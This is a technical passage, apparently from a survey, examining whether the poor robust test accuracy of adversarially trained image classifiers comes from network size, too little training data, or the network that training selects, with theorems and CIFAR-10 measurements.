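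In this example, a larger network improves test accuracy even though the smaller one could already represent a good classifier. The same might be true of robust test accuracy, so the fact that it rises with width on CIFAR-10 does not show that the narrower networks were too small to represent a more robust classifier.

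## The view that the shortage is of data

All the CIFAR-10 networks in Li and Li's width experiment learned from the same 50,000 images. On the data view, the number of images matters more than the width of the network. In the strongest version of this view, 50,000 images contain too little information to identify a robust classifier, so no learning procedure could find one, however large its network.

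Networks in use already classify nearly all their training images correctly under attack, which suggests that they are large enough for the data they have. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* adds evidence that does not depend on the choice of attack. It reports results for networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, so a prediction is guaranteed to be robust if the top class leads the others by a large enough margin. After 3,000 epochs, one such network had a guaranteed accuracy of almost 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images for Euclidean perturbations of length 1, about twice the common radius of 128/255. Its accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

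This does not yet address Li and colleagues' claim that fitting a finite training set reveals little about new points. Supporters of the data view also need to explain why more parameters would not help.

### A model in which a linear classifier is enough

Schmidt and colleagues give such a reason for a simple distribution, two overlapping clouds of points. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

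$$x = y\mu+\sigma g,$$

where $\mu$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ is independent standard normal noise in each coordinate. The noise level $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimension the noise in a coordinate is much larger than the typical coordinate of $\mu$, which is about 1. The learner computes the average

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i$$

and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$.

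With high probability, a single training example gives this classifier a clean test error of at most 1%. It needs on the order of $\delta^2\sqrt d$ examples for a robust test error of at most 1% under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius $\delta$, when $\delta$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$.

The two numbers differ because of how errors in the weights add up. Each weight $w_j$ equals $\mu_j$ plus a random error of size $\sigma/\sqrt N$. On an unaltered test point, these errors multiply random noise, and most of the products cancel. An attacker can shift every coordinate by $\delta$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\delta\sum_j|w_j|$. No terms cancel in $\sum_j|w_j|$, which is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt N$ when the errors dominate the weights. The mean score before the attack is about $d$, so the classifier withstands the attack only if $N$ exceeds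 about $0.64\,\delta^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\delta^2\sqrt d$.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\mu$ is $1$ or $-1$, $\sigma=5$ and $\delta=0.5$. The mean score is then about 10,000, and the other quantities depend on the number of training examples as follows.

| Training examples | Standard deviation of the score | Reduction by the attack | Clean test error | Robust test error |
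|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 20,300 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 1,350 | 10,800 | practically 0 | about 70% |
| 10 | 940 | 7,500 | practically 0 | about 0.4% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learner, however elaborate, has an expected robust test error of almost 1/2 when it has fewer than order $\delta^2\sqrt d/\log d$ training examples. In the proof, they draw $\mu$ at random from a normal distribution. Given the training data, the best estimate of $\mu$ is some vector $z$. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive example comes from a normal distribution centred at $z$, and a new negative example from the same distribution centred at $-z$. With few training examples, no coordinate of $z$ is larger than $\delta$, so the attacker can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred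 at zero, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

This result does not depend on network size. The classifier that predicts the sign of $\mu\cdot x$ is robust and has just $d$ parameters, so the learner lacks only a good enough estimate of $\mu$.

The extra data needed is modest, however. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so ignoring constants, the model explains needing at most a few dozen times as much data. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the bound might not apply to real images, because the images may have less noise than the model's data or because the learner may have prior information about the right classifier, for example from the network's architecture.

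Their second model shows how much the layout can matter. As in Nakkiran's first construction, the data have many coordinates of $+1$ or $-1$ that each weakly indicate the class, except that here the learner does not know which sign belongs to which class. Linear classifiers again need far more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But if the classifier first rounds the coordinates, one example is enough for both.

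MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried a similar step on MNIST, replacing the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholds. The network then reached good robust test accuracy with far fewer training images. The original network could have learned these thresholds, so the change only reduced what the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no noticeable difference.

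They also trained networks on subsets of real datasets and took the best result for each subset over several network sizes and training radii. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### How many examples the grid distribution requires

The grid distribution that Li and colleagues used to prove their size bound requires exponentially many examples as well as exponentially many parameters. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves the requirement on examples for a similar distribution, whose positions are the corners of a cube, and the same argument applies to the grid.

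Let the $n=K^{d-1}$ grid positions have random labels, and let all positions be equally likely. A training set of $N$ examples covers at most $N$ of them. At any other position $p$, the attacker moves the data point onto the hyperplane, to $(p,\tfrac12)$. The learner's answer there depends only on the training data, which contain no information about the label of $p$, so it is wrong with probability 1/2. Any learner, with a network of any size, therefore satisfies

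$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{robust test error}\big]\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(1-\frac Nn\Big).$$

For $2\varepsilon=0.2$ and $d=101$, there are $5^{100}\approx7.9\times10^{69}$ positions. With 50,000 training examples, $N/n$ is about $6\times10^{-66}$, so the expected robust test error is almost exactly 50%. Lowering it to 10% would take at least $6.3\times10^{69}$ examples, even though clean classification remains easy.

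On this distribution, training a larger network on the same data would not help. The size theorem alone is therefore not enough to tell a shortage of parameters from a shortage of data. If CIFAR-10 resembled the grid distribution, either shortage could explain why networks have low robust test accuracy on it.

The cube shows that a training set can be too small even when a network of practical size is large enough. In 23 dimensions, the first 22 coordinates select one of $2^{22}$ corners, about 4.2 million, and the last coordinate weakly indicates the label. With 50,000 examples, any learner has an expected robust test error of at least 49.4%. But for every labelling, there is a robust network of practical size. It rounds the first 22 coordinates to $+1$ or $-1$ and has one ReLU unit for each corner of the rarer class, active only at that corner. Each unit has 22 incoming weights, a bias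 and an outgoing weight, so the network has at most about 50 million parameters, close to the 46 million of the 34-layer Wide ResNet.

Exponentially many examples are also enough for any separated data. Suppose some classifier on the $d$-dimensional unit cube is robust at an ℓ∞ radius $r$. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* shows that with $N=37\lceil1/r\rceil^d$ training examples, copying the label of the nearest example gives at least 99% robust accuracy at radius $r/2$, on average over training sets. The cube can be divided into $M=\lceil 1/r\rceil^d$ cells with sides of at most $r$. Points of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, so a training example in the same cell as a test point has the right label. It also stays nearer than any example of another class when the test point is perturbed by up to $r/2$. A cell with probability $p$ contains the test point but no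 training example with probability $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(eN)$. The probability that this happens in any of the $M$ cells is therefore at most $M/(eN)=1/(37e)$, just under 1%.

### The reply from the size account

Defenders of the size account can answer that their theorem is about a single distribution. For a hard labelling of the grid, even a learner that knew the distribution could not produce a small robust network. The data bound is an average over all labellings, and it does not apply to a learner that already knows the correct one.

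The reply is correct, so even with enough data the network would still have too few parameters. But for the hardest labellings at $d=101$, knowing the distribution means having a list of $7.9\times10^{69}$ labels. No learner could learn them from a realistic training set, so on the grid the shortage of parameters would never be the only obstacle.

The accounts predict different results from larger training sets. If network size is the limit, the robust test accuracy of a network of practical size should level off however many images it trains on, whereas if data are the limit, it should keep rising until it is close to clean accuracy. Experiments with additional or generated images provide direct evidence on this question.

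### How the need for data depends on size

Two theorems from 2026 connect the two shortages. Both are results in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the study of how many examples guarantee a low error with high probability, whatever the distribution, if some classifier in a given family has a low error. Before them, the best known bounds for robust learning were exponential in the family's VC dimension, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes.

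Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that the number need only grow linearly. If some classifier in a family with VC dimension $v$ has a robust test error of zero, then

$$N=O\Big(\frac{v+\log(1/\beta)}{\eta}\Big)$$

examples are enough for a robust test error of $\eta$, except with probability $\beta$. This holds for every choice of allowed perturbations, and it is the same number as for clean accuracy.

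Hanneke and Shaeiri's method keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and finds the member of the family with the lowest robust training error on the examples kept, which is an idealized form of adversarial training. It repeats this for every possible subset and takes a majority vote.

The proof counts how often the vote fails on an example that it has not seen. Suppose that for $q$ of the training examples, the vote of classifiers trained without example $i$ is wrong at some perturbed version $z_i$ of it. At least half of those classifiers are wrong at $z_i$. Any classifier trained with example $i$ is right there, because it fits its own examples robustly. A classifier that is wrong at $r$ of these points has therefore seen none of the $r$ examples, and only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of all subsets leave all of them out. On the other hand, a short count shows that at least 1/16 of the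 subsets give classifiers that are wrong at $q/5$ or more of the points. A family with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ patterns of right and wrong answers on $q\ge v$ points, so

$$\frac1{16}\le\Big(\frac{eq}{v}\Big)^v2^{-q/5}.$$

This is impossible once $q$ reaches $60v$. At most $60v$ of the examples can fail, however many there are, so the expected robust test error is of order $v/N$.

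The theorem is consistent with the findings of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the guarantee requires order $d$ examples for both clean and robust accuracy. The Gaussian model needs fewer than that for either one, with a single example enough for clean accuracy and about $\sqrt d$ for robust accuracy. Robustness can therefore require more data on a particular distribution even though it requires no additional data in the worst case over all distributions.

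The theorem implies that when networks need exponentially many examples, they also need exponentially many parameters. If ReLU networks with $P$ parameters could be robust for every labelling of the grid, order $P^2$ examples would be enough to learn any of these labellings, because the networks' VC dimension is at most of that order. Learning the grid takes order $n$ examples, so $P$ must be at least of order $\sqrt n=K^{(d-1)/2}$. The exponent is the same as in the improved version of the size bound. The converse fails for smaller requirements, as the 23-dimensional cube shows.

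A similar relation holds for ordinary accuracy. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider the smallest number of parameters a network needs to memorize almost any training set from a distribution. Networks of that size generalize once the number of examples is about the square of the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These guarantees are too loose to show how many images CIFAR-10 requires. Even if a network the size of a ResNet-18 could be robust, the guarantee would require billions of images, because the bound on the network's VC dimension is several billion. The same calculation also gives billions of images for clean accuracy, for which 50,000 are plainly enough.

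### When more data are not enough

The vote in these methods is essential. Montasser and two colleagues proved in 2019 that for some families with VC dimension 1, no learner whose output must belong to the family can learn robustly, however much data it has. Adversarial training is such a learner, because it returns a single network of a fixed layout.

A majority vote of networks is a larger network. Montasser shows that the number of voters needed is on the order of the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers that suitable inputs can split in every possible way. For some families of classifiers, this dimension is exponential in $v$, and with fewer calls to the training procedure, learning can fail regardless of the number of examples. For networks of threshold units, it is only polynomial in $v$. Learning a robust classifier can thus require a larger model than representing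 one does, even when data are plentiful. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting may add capacity much as enlarging a network does, but leave open whether it would improve adversarial training in practice.

With some methods, a larger training set can even lower the clean accuracy of a robust model, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

### Perturbations that change the correct label

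One line of work seems to show that learning can require exponentially many examples even with a very small network. A monotone conjunction is a rule that gives the label 1 exactly when certain bits of the input are all 1. Without an attacker, learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to the length of the input. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) proves that if inputs are uniformly random and an attacker can flip $k$ bits, learning takes at least $2^{\kappa k}$ examples for every $\kappa<2$, provided the input is long enough.

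Suppose a learner must choose between two rules of $2k$ bits each, with no bit in common. For $k=10$, about one random input in a million satisfies a given rule. A learner with 50,000 examples will probably see only the label 0, so it cannot tell which rule is correct. This hardly affects clean accuracy, because the answer 0 is almost always right. But in more than half of all inputs, at least ten of the correct rule's twenty bits are already 1, and the attacker can set the others to 1. The correct answer then becomes 1, and the learner has to know the rule to answer correctly. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that the amount of data needed remains exponential in $k$ even if the learner can also ask for the correct labels of inputs near its training examples.

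The theorems of 2026 do not rule this out, even though a single ReLU unit can compute the correct rule, because they use a different definition of robustness. In this example, a perturbed input has its own correct label, which may differ from the original's, and inputs from the two classes can differ by a single bit. In adversarial training on images, the perturbed image keeps the original label and the classes are much farther apart, so the example has little bearing on CIFAR-10.

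### The effect of separation

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on how far apart the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data that a linear classifier can separate robustly. If the gap between the classes is just large enough for the perturbation radius, reaching a robust error of $\eta$ can take order $d/\eta$ examples in dimension $d$, even where an accurate classifier is easier to find. If the gap is slightly larger, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the dimension.

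This result requires a robust linear classifier, and none exists for the grid distribution. Even when the grid's classes are much farther apart than the perturbation radius, learning to classify them robustly takes exponentially many examples. Wide separation therefore reduces the need for data only if the robust classifier is also simple.

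## The view that training selects the wrong network

Even if a robust network of practical size exists and the training images contain enough information to find it, adversarial training may end at a different network. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust accuracy declines late in training, so the final network is somewhat less robust than an earlier checkpoint. A stronger claim is that gradient-based training also misses networks far more robust than any of its checkpoints. Several theorems show this for simple data.

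### A large margin without robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the problem with $d$ training points $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, one on each coordinate axis. Half have the label $y_i=+1$ and half $-1$. Two networks with one ReLU unit per point fit these data:

$$f_1(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d y_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{d}-1\Big),\qquad f_2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d y_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{x_i\cdot x}{d}\Big).$$

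Both networks output exactly $y_i$ at $x_i$. In $f_1$, the bias of $-1$ keeps every unit off except near its own point, so an attacker needs a perturbation of Euclidean length at least $\sqrt d/2$ to change a prediction, which is 27.7 for $d=3{,}072$. In $f_2$, each training point lies at the threshold where all the other units switch on. A small step toward all the points of the other class activates $d/2$ units at once, and a perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to reverse the output, whatever the value of $d$.

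Ordinary training favours networks like $f_2$. With the logistic loss, the parameters $\theta$ keep growing after the network has classified every training example correctly. For gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

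The squared parameters add up to $2d+4$ in $f_1$ and $d+1$ in $f_2$, so $f_2$ is better by this criterion. For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also give the greatest distance to the decision boundary. In a network with several units, minimizing the weights can conflict with maximizing that distance.

The theorem covers $m$ nearly orthogonal training points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with a fixed share in each class. Some network with $m$ units is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ at every training point. But for a network of any width at any stationary point of the problem above, a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, added or subtracted depending on the point, reverses the prediction at every training point.

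For randomly placed points, the theorem applies only to training sets of up to about $\sqrt d$ points, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets, with up to $d^{1.5}$ points. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still reversed the predictions for all points on the margin, which made up at least 92% of each training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the perturbation length required.

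### From training points to test points

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new data. Their data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length $\sqrt d$. Each cluster has one label, and the points scatter around its centre with normal noise. A network with one unit per cluster,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\,\sigma\Big(\frac{4\,\mu_j\cdot x}{d}-2\Big),$$

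classifies almost all test points correctly and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. Gradient flow instead approaches a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy on which a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses almost every prediction. This holds for every width and for training sets with at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples.

The trained network behaves much like a linear classifier that sums the centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier is sensitive to changes in $k$ directions at once, whereas the robust network has only one active unit near any data point. The table compares the two for $d=3{,}072$, with exactly orthogonal centres and no noise.

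| Clusters | Parameters of the robust network | Perturbation it withstands | Perturbation that defeats the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,740 | 27.7 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 307,400 | 27.7 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 922,200 | 27.7 | 3.2 |

On these data, neither a shortage of parameters nor a shortage of examples causes the lack of robustness.

Both theorems show that gradient methods can miss a small robust network, but they concern ordinary training on unaltered examples, not adversarial training. The networks of Vardi and colleagues fail under attack even on their own training points, where adversarial training succeeds almost completely. For tight clusters, that success would carry over to new data. If the noise has standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, two points in the same cluster are about 1.4 apart. A network that is robust at radius 20 around one training point per cluster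 is then robust at radius 18.6 around nearly every test point, so these data could not produce the CGRO pattern at such a radius.

### Averaged features and finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the weights that ordinary gradient descent learns on similar clusters when the centres are exactly orthogonal and only the first layer is trained. From small initial weights, each unit that counts toward the positive class learns weights close to a multiple of the sum of all positive centres, and each negative unit learns weights close to a multiple of the sum of all negative centres. The network then has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

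This happens after a finite number of steps, whereas gradient flow can take an extremely long time to approach its limit. The proof requires the dimension $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion dimensions, ignoring constants. A simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging.

The result changes if training uses finer labels, with the cluster number in place of the class. Each unit then aligns with a single centre. Summing the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that is robust at a radius of order $\sqrt d$ and has a similar number of units.

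A network can fit the finer labels without being robust. Li, Pan and colleagues construct one in which each unit combines its own cluster centre with the sum of all cluster centres in its class. It predicts the clusters almost perfectly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still make it misclassify inputs. Gradient descent nevertheless finds the robust solution when it trains on cluster labels and the fragile one when it trains on class labels.

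They also trained one ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and another on the same classes merged into two groups of five. The network trained on ten classes was more robust when both had to distinguish the two groups under attack. The result was the same on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits. But ten labels are already standard for CIFAR-10, and ordinary training with them still gives very low robust test accuracy. Even finer labels might help, but they did not test this, and they did not use adversarial training in this experiment.

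### Adversarial training on patch data

Li and Li analyse adversarial training itself on synthetic inputs made up of patches. One patch of each input is $\alpha y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1, $y$ is the label and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain normal noise perpendicular to $w^*$. The attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$, by up to a radius $\delta$ slightly below $\alpha$. The remaining signal $\alpha-\delta$ is weaker than the original by a factor of more than $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same $m$ filters $w_r$ to every patch $X_j$. With the simplifications in the proof, it computes

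$$f(X)=\frac12\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_j (w_r\cdot X_j)^q$$

for an odd power $q\ge3$.

Training first aligns the filters with $w^*$ until the signal is enough to classify clean inputs. The alignment then nearly stops, because under attack the signal contributes less than $d^{-q/2}$ of what it contributes on clean inputs. The filters then fit the noise patches of each training example until the noise alone is enough to classify that example correctly, even under attack. The noise is different in new inputs, so fitting it does not help there. Adversarial training thus provably produces a CGRO classifier, with a robust test error of at least about 1/2.

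A single filter $w=c\,w^*$ with $c>0$ is a small robust classifier for these data. It gives zero on every noise patch, and it gives the correct sign on the signal patch because at least $\alpha-\delta$ of the signal survives any allowed attack. It has only $d$ weights and a robust test error of zero, and increasing $c$ makes the robust training loss as small as desired. The network in the theorem can represent this filter by setting all other filters to zero, so the size gap cannot be the cause in this model. The data are also sufficient in principle. Two examples identify $w^*$ up to its sign, because only their signal patches are parallel, and a label then gives the sign.

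The restriction on the attacker is essential. Suppose the signal's position varies and the attacker can change every patch. A positive input with its signal in one patch and a negative input with its signal in another are only about $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ apart. This is less than $2\delta$, so no classifier could be robust on both.

Li and Li also simulated this kind of training with 20 examples. The network had 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But they set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 10, and the theorem requires $\delta<\alpha$. The attack can then erase the signal completely, so no classifier can have an expected robust test accuracy above 50%. The simulation therefore illustrates memorization of noise, but it doesn't show that training fails to find a robust classifier when one exists.

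### How robustness changes during training

Other accounts try to explain why the robust generalization gap grows as training continues. One uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. If replacing one training example changes the loss on every input by at most $b$, the expected difference between test and training loss is also at most $b$. The bound holds because a test example comes from the same distribution as the training examples and could equally well have been one of them.

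Adversarial training tends to be less stable than ordinary training, partly because its gradient has the jumps that Dong and colleagues observed. Two training runs that differ in one example can therefore diverge even on steps where they use the same examples. Li and Li cite stability analyses by Xing and colleagues (2021) and Xiao and colleagues (2022), which suggest that the robust generalization gap increases with the number of training steps.

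In a simple version of this argument, each training step can add an amount proportional to the learning rate, so the bound on the gap grows with the sum of the learning rates. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule, about 95% of that sum comes before the late decline begins. The bound therefore allows the decline but does not predict when it starts.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute the late decline to the sign function in the PGD attack. If a component of the gradient changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the sign function reverses the whole step for that pixel value. Rice and colleagues found a smaller decline under ℓ2 perturbations, which is consistent with this explanation because ℓ2 attacks normally rescale the gradient instead of taking signs. Since the decline did not disappear, the sign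 function is unlikely to be the only cause.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, follow the learning process over time with a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a random distribution of networks instead of a single one. Let $Q$ be the distribution of parameters that results from training on random batches, and $P$ a distribution fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

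$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat L]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta}+\frac{\beta C^2}{8N}+\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\beta},$$

where $L$ and $\hat L$ are the robust test and training losses, $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\beta>0$ is a constant chosen in advance. The KL term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$.

Near a given set of parameters, the average training loss $\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat L]$ includes the sum $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i s_i^2$. Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$ of parameter space, and $s_i^2$ is the variance of the parameters in that direction. Once training has settled at a learning rate $\eta$,

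$$\lambda_i s_i^2=\frac{\eta\,g_i}{(1-\kappa)\big(2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)\big)},$$

where $g_i$ is the variance of the gradient between batches and $\kappa$ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over into the next one. The formula requires $\lambda_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. At the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 but 380 for a rate of 0.01. A lower learning rate therefore lets training enter regions of much higher curvature.

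Xu and Zhang estimated these quantities at each epoch for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, using up to 20 directions of highest curvature. The sum dropped sharply right after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. By epoch 150, the highest curvatures had risen fourfold, the gradient variances had doubled, and the sum had risen with the robust test error. In the last stage of ordinary training, by contrast, both curvature and gradient variance fell almost to zero.

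The match in timing between epochs 100 and 150 is suggestive, but the bound does not establish a cause. The sum measures how much random fluctuations raise the training loss. In the bound, only the KL term allows for a gap between test and training loss that changes during training, and the part of it that Xu and Zhang tracked stayed roughly constant within each stage.

These accounts concern the late decline more than the large gap already present at the best checkpoint. They are compatible with a size gap because they do not address whether a much more robust network of the same size exists.

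### When finding the robust network is computationally hard

A small robust network may exist but be too hard for any efficient algorithm to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved a version of this for algorithms that use only statistical queries. These algorithms can obtain averages of functions over the data, each with a small error, but cannot access individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples.

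In their task, a simple linear classifier has high clean accuracy, but robust classification depends on a few hidden directions. The two classes are well separated along these directions, but many of the classes' averages match those of a normal distribution and so reveal almost nothing. A polynomial number of examples is enough to find a robust classifier if time is unlimited, but a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers it receives have exponentially small errors. This result requires no unproved assumption, but it does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification.

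*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness result to all efficient algorithms, under a cryptographic assumption that Degwekar and colleagues identify as the hardness of factoring large numbers. One class consists of the outputs of a pseudorandom generator and the other of truly random strings, and every input has an extra bit that reveals its class. An attacker can erase that bit. Someone who knows a secret factorization can still tell the classes apart, but the known efficient method tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the input.

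Degwekar and colleagues increased this tolerance to one-eighth of all bits, under the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they make it possible to build a pseudorandom function $F_s$. Without the secret key $s$, no efficient algorithm can tell its values from coin flips. The two classes follow the pattern of their example with a random function $g$, with $F_s$ in its place:

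$$\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(z,F_s(z))\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(z,1-F_s(z))\big),$$

where $z$ is a random string and Encode is the error-correcting code. If an attacker erases the first bit, a classifier that contains the key can decode the rest, compute $F_s(z)$ and identify the class. An efficient learner cannot acquire this ability from examples, because it would then be able to predict the pseudorandom function.

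The robust classifier here is small, because ReLU units can compute AND and NOT on bits, and so a network of polynomial size can carry out the decoding and evaluate $F_s$. A number of examples proportional to the length of the key is enough for a learner with unlimited time. An efficient learner can still produce a CGRO classifier by reading the first bit and memorizing the training examples robustly, so the same pattern can arise without a size gap or a shortage of data.

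A second construction uses a random linear code. One class consists of its codewords, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. The hardness depends on either learning parity with noise, which is the problem of telling slightly corrupted codewords from random strings, or learning with errors, which is the same kind of problem in arithmetic modulo a large number. In the version with bits, the efficient robust classifier tolerates on the order of √n changes to an input of length n.

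No one has proved any of these cryptographic assumptions, and a proof of any of them would show that P differs from NP. As of early December 2026, no published algorithm for ordinary computers refutes any of them. A large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm, so the factoring assumption can hold only against ordinary computers. No polynomial-time quantum algorithm is known for learning parity with noise or for the general form of learning with errors.

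Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural images could give rise to cryptography, so they suggest, optimistically, that where robust classifiers exist, an efficient algorithm for learning them may exist too. As they point out, their argument applies only if a single efficient attack defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Attacks such as PGD use the gradient of the particular network they target, so their success against many trained networks does not show that such a universal attack exists.

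## Whether natural images resemble the distributions used in the proofs

The exponential size bound applies to photographs only if their labels near class boundaries are about as irregular as labels assigned by coin flip on the grid. This is the first point on which the competing explanations disagree. If real labels are more regular, a robust network of practical size may exist, and the low robust test accuracy must have another cause.

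Part of the grid construction has a counterpart in real images. On the grid, a simple rule classifies the clean data, but a small perturbation can make the rule misclassify any data point. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report a similar result for CIFAR-10. Their ordinarily trained Wide ResNet classified 93.8% of the clean test images correctly, but none of them under a PGD attack at a radius of about 8/255. It is less clear whether the labels in real images still follow a pattern that a small network can use once an attack has made the simple rules fail.

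### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured separation by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance between pixel values. The table gives the smallest distances they found. The robustness ratio uses the separation within the training set, and the last column gives the robust test accuracy of their adversarially trained networks under ten steps of PGD.

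| Dataset | Radius | Separation, training images | Separation, test to training images | Robustness ratio | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 | 82.3% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes. The values for this dataset and SVHN exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

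In every row the separation is more than twice the radius, so some function classifies all these training images robustly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the separation of the whole distribution from a finite sample, since each additional image can only lower the minimum. But they argue that very close pairs must be rare, because none appear between the test and training sets.

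Separation does not explain why some datasets are harder than others. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same robustness ratio, but their robust test accuracies differ by more than 50 points. SVHN has a much less favourable ratio than CIFAR-10 but higher robust accuracy.

The separation between classes also does not show that the labels are regular. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The smallest distance was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both above 0.063, which is twice the perturbation radius. The training images would therefore have a robust classifier even if their labels were random.

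On average, the nearest image with a different label is 0.479 away with the true labels and 0.476 away with random ones. When ten labels are assigned at random, about nine-tenths of the images have a different label from any given image, so the nearest of these is usually the nearest image overall. A typical CIFAR-10 image is therefore about 15 perturbation radii from its nearest neighbour of any class. The dataset is too sparse to show directly how labels vary over distances comparable to the perturbation.

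Yang and colleagues also trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. They offer this as proof that standard networks can implement a robust classifier. The network is evidently large enough for the benchmark's own images, but Li and colleagues' objection also applies, because a network that robustly memorizes a finite set of images may not be robust on new ones.

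### In how many dimensions images vary

The bounds for data on a manifold depend on its intrinsic dimension $k$. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between neighbouring images. If data fill a $k$-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within distance $r$ of an image grows like $r^k$. In high dimension, most of an image's nearest neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance from it. With $T_1\le\dots\le T_q$ as the Euclidean distances from image $x$ to its $q$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

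$$\hat k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\ln\frac{T_q}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

For example, if the nearer neighbours are on average 4% closer than the $q$-th, the estimate is about 25. Pope and colleagues averaged the inverse of this estimate over many images and then inverted the average. For CIFAR-10 they obtained 13 with three neighbours, 21 with five, 25 with ten and 26 with twenty. Their estimates ranged from 7 to 13 for MNIST and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

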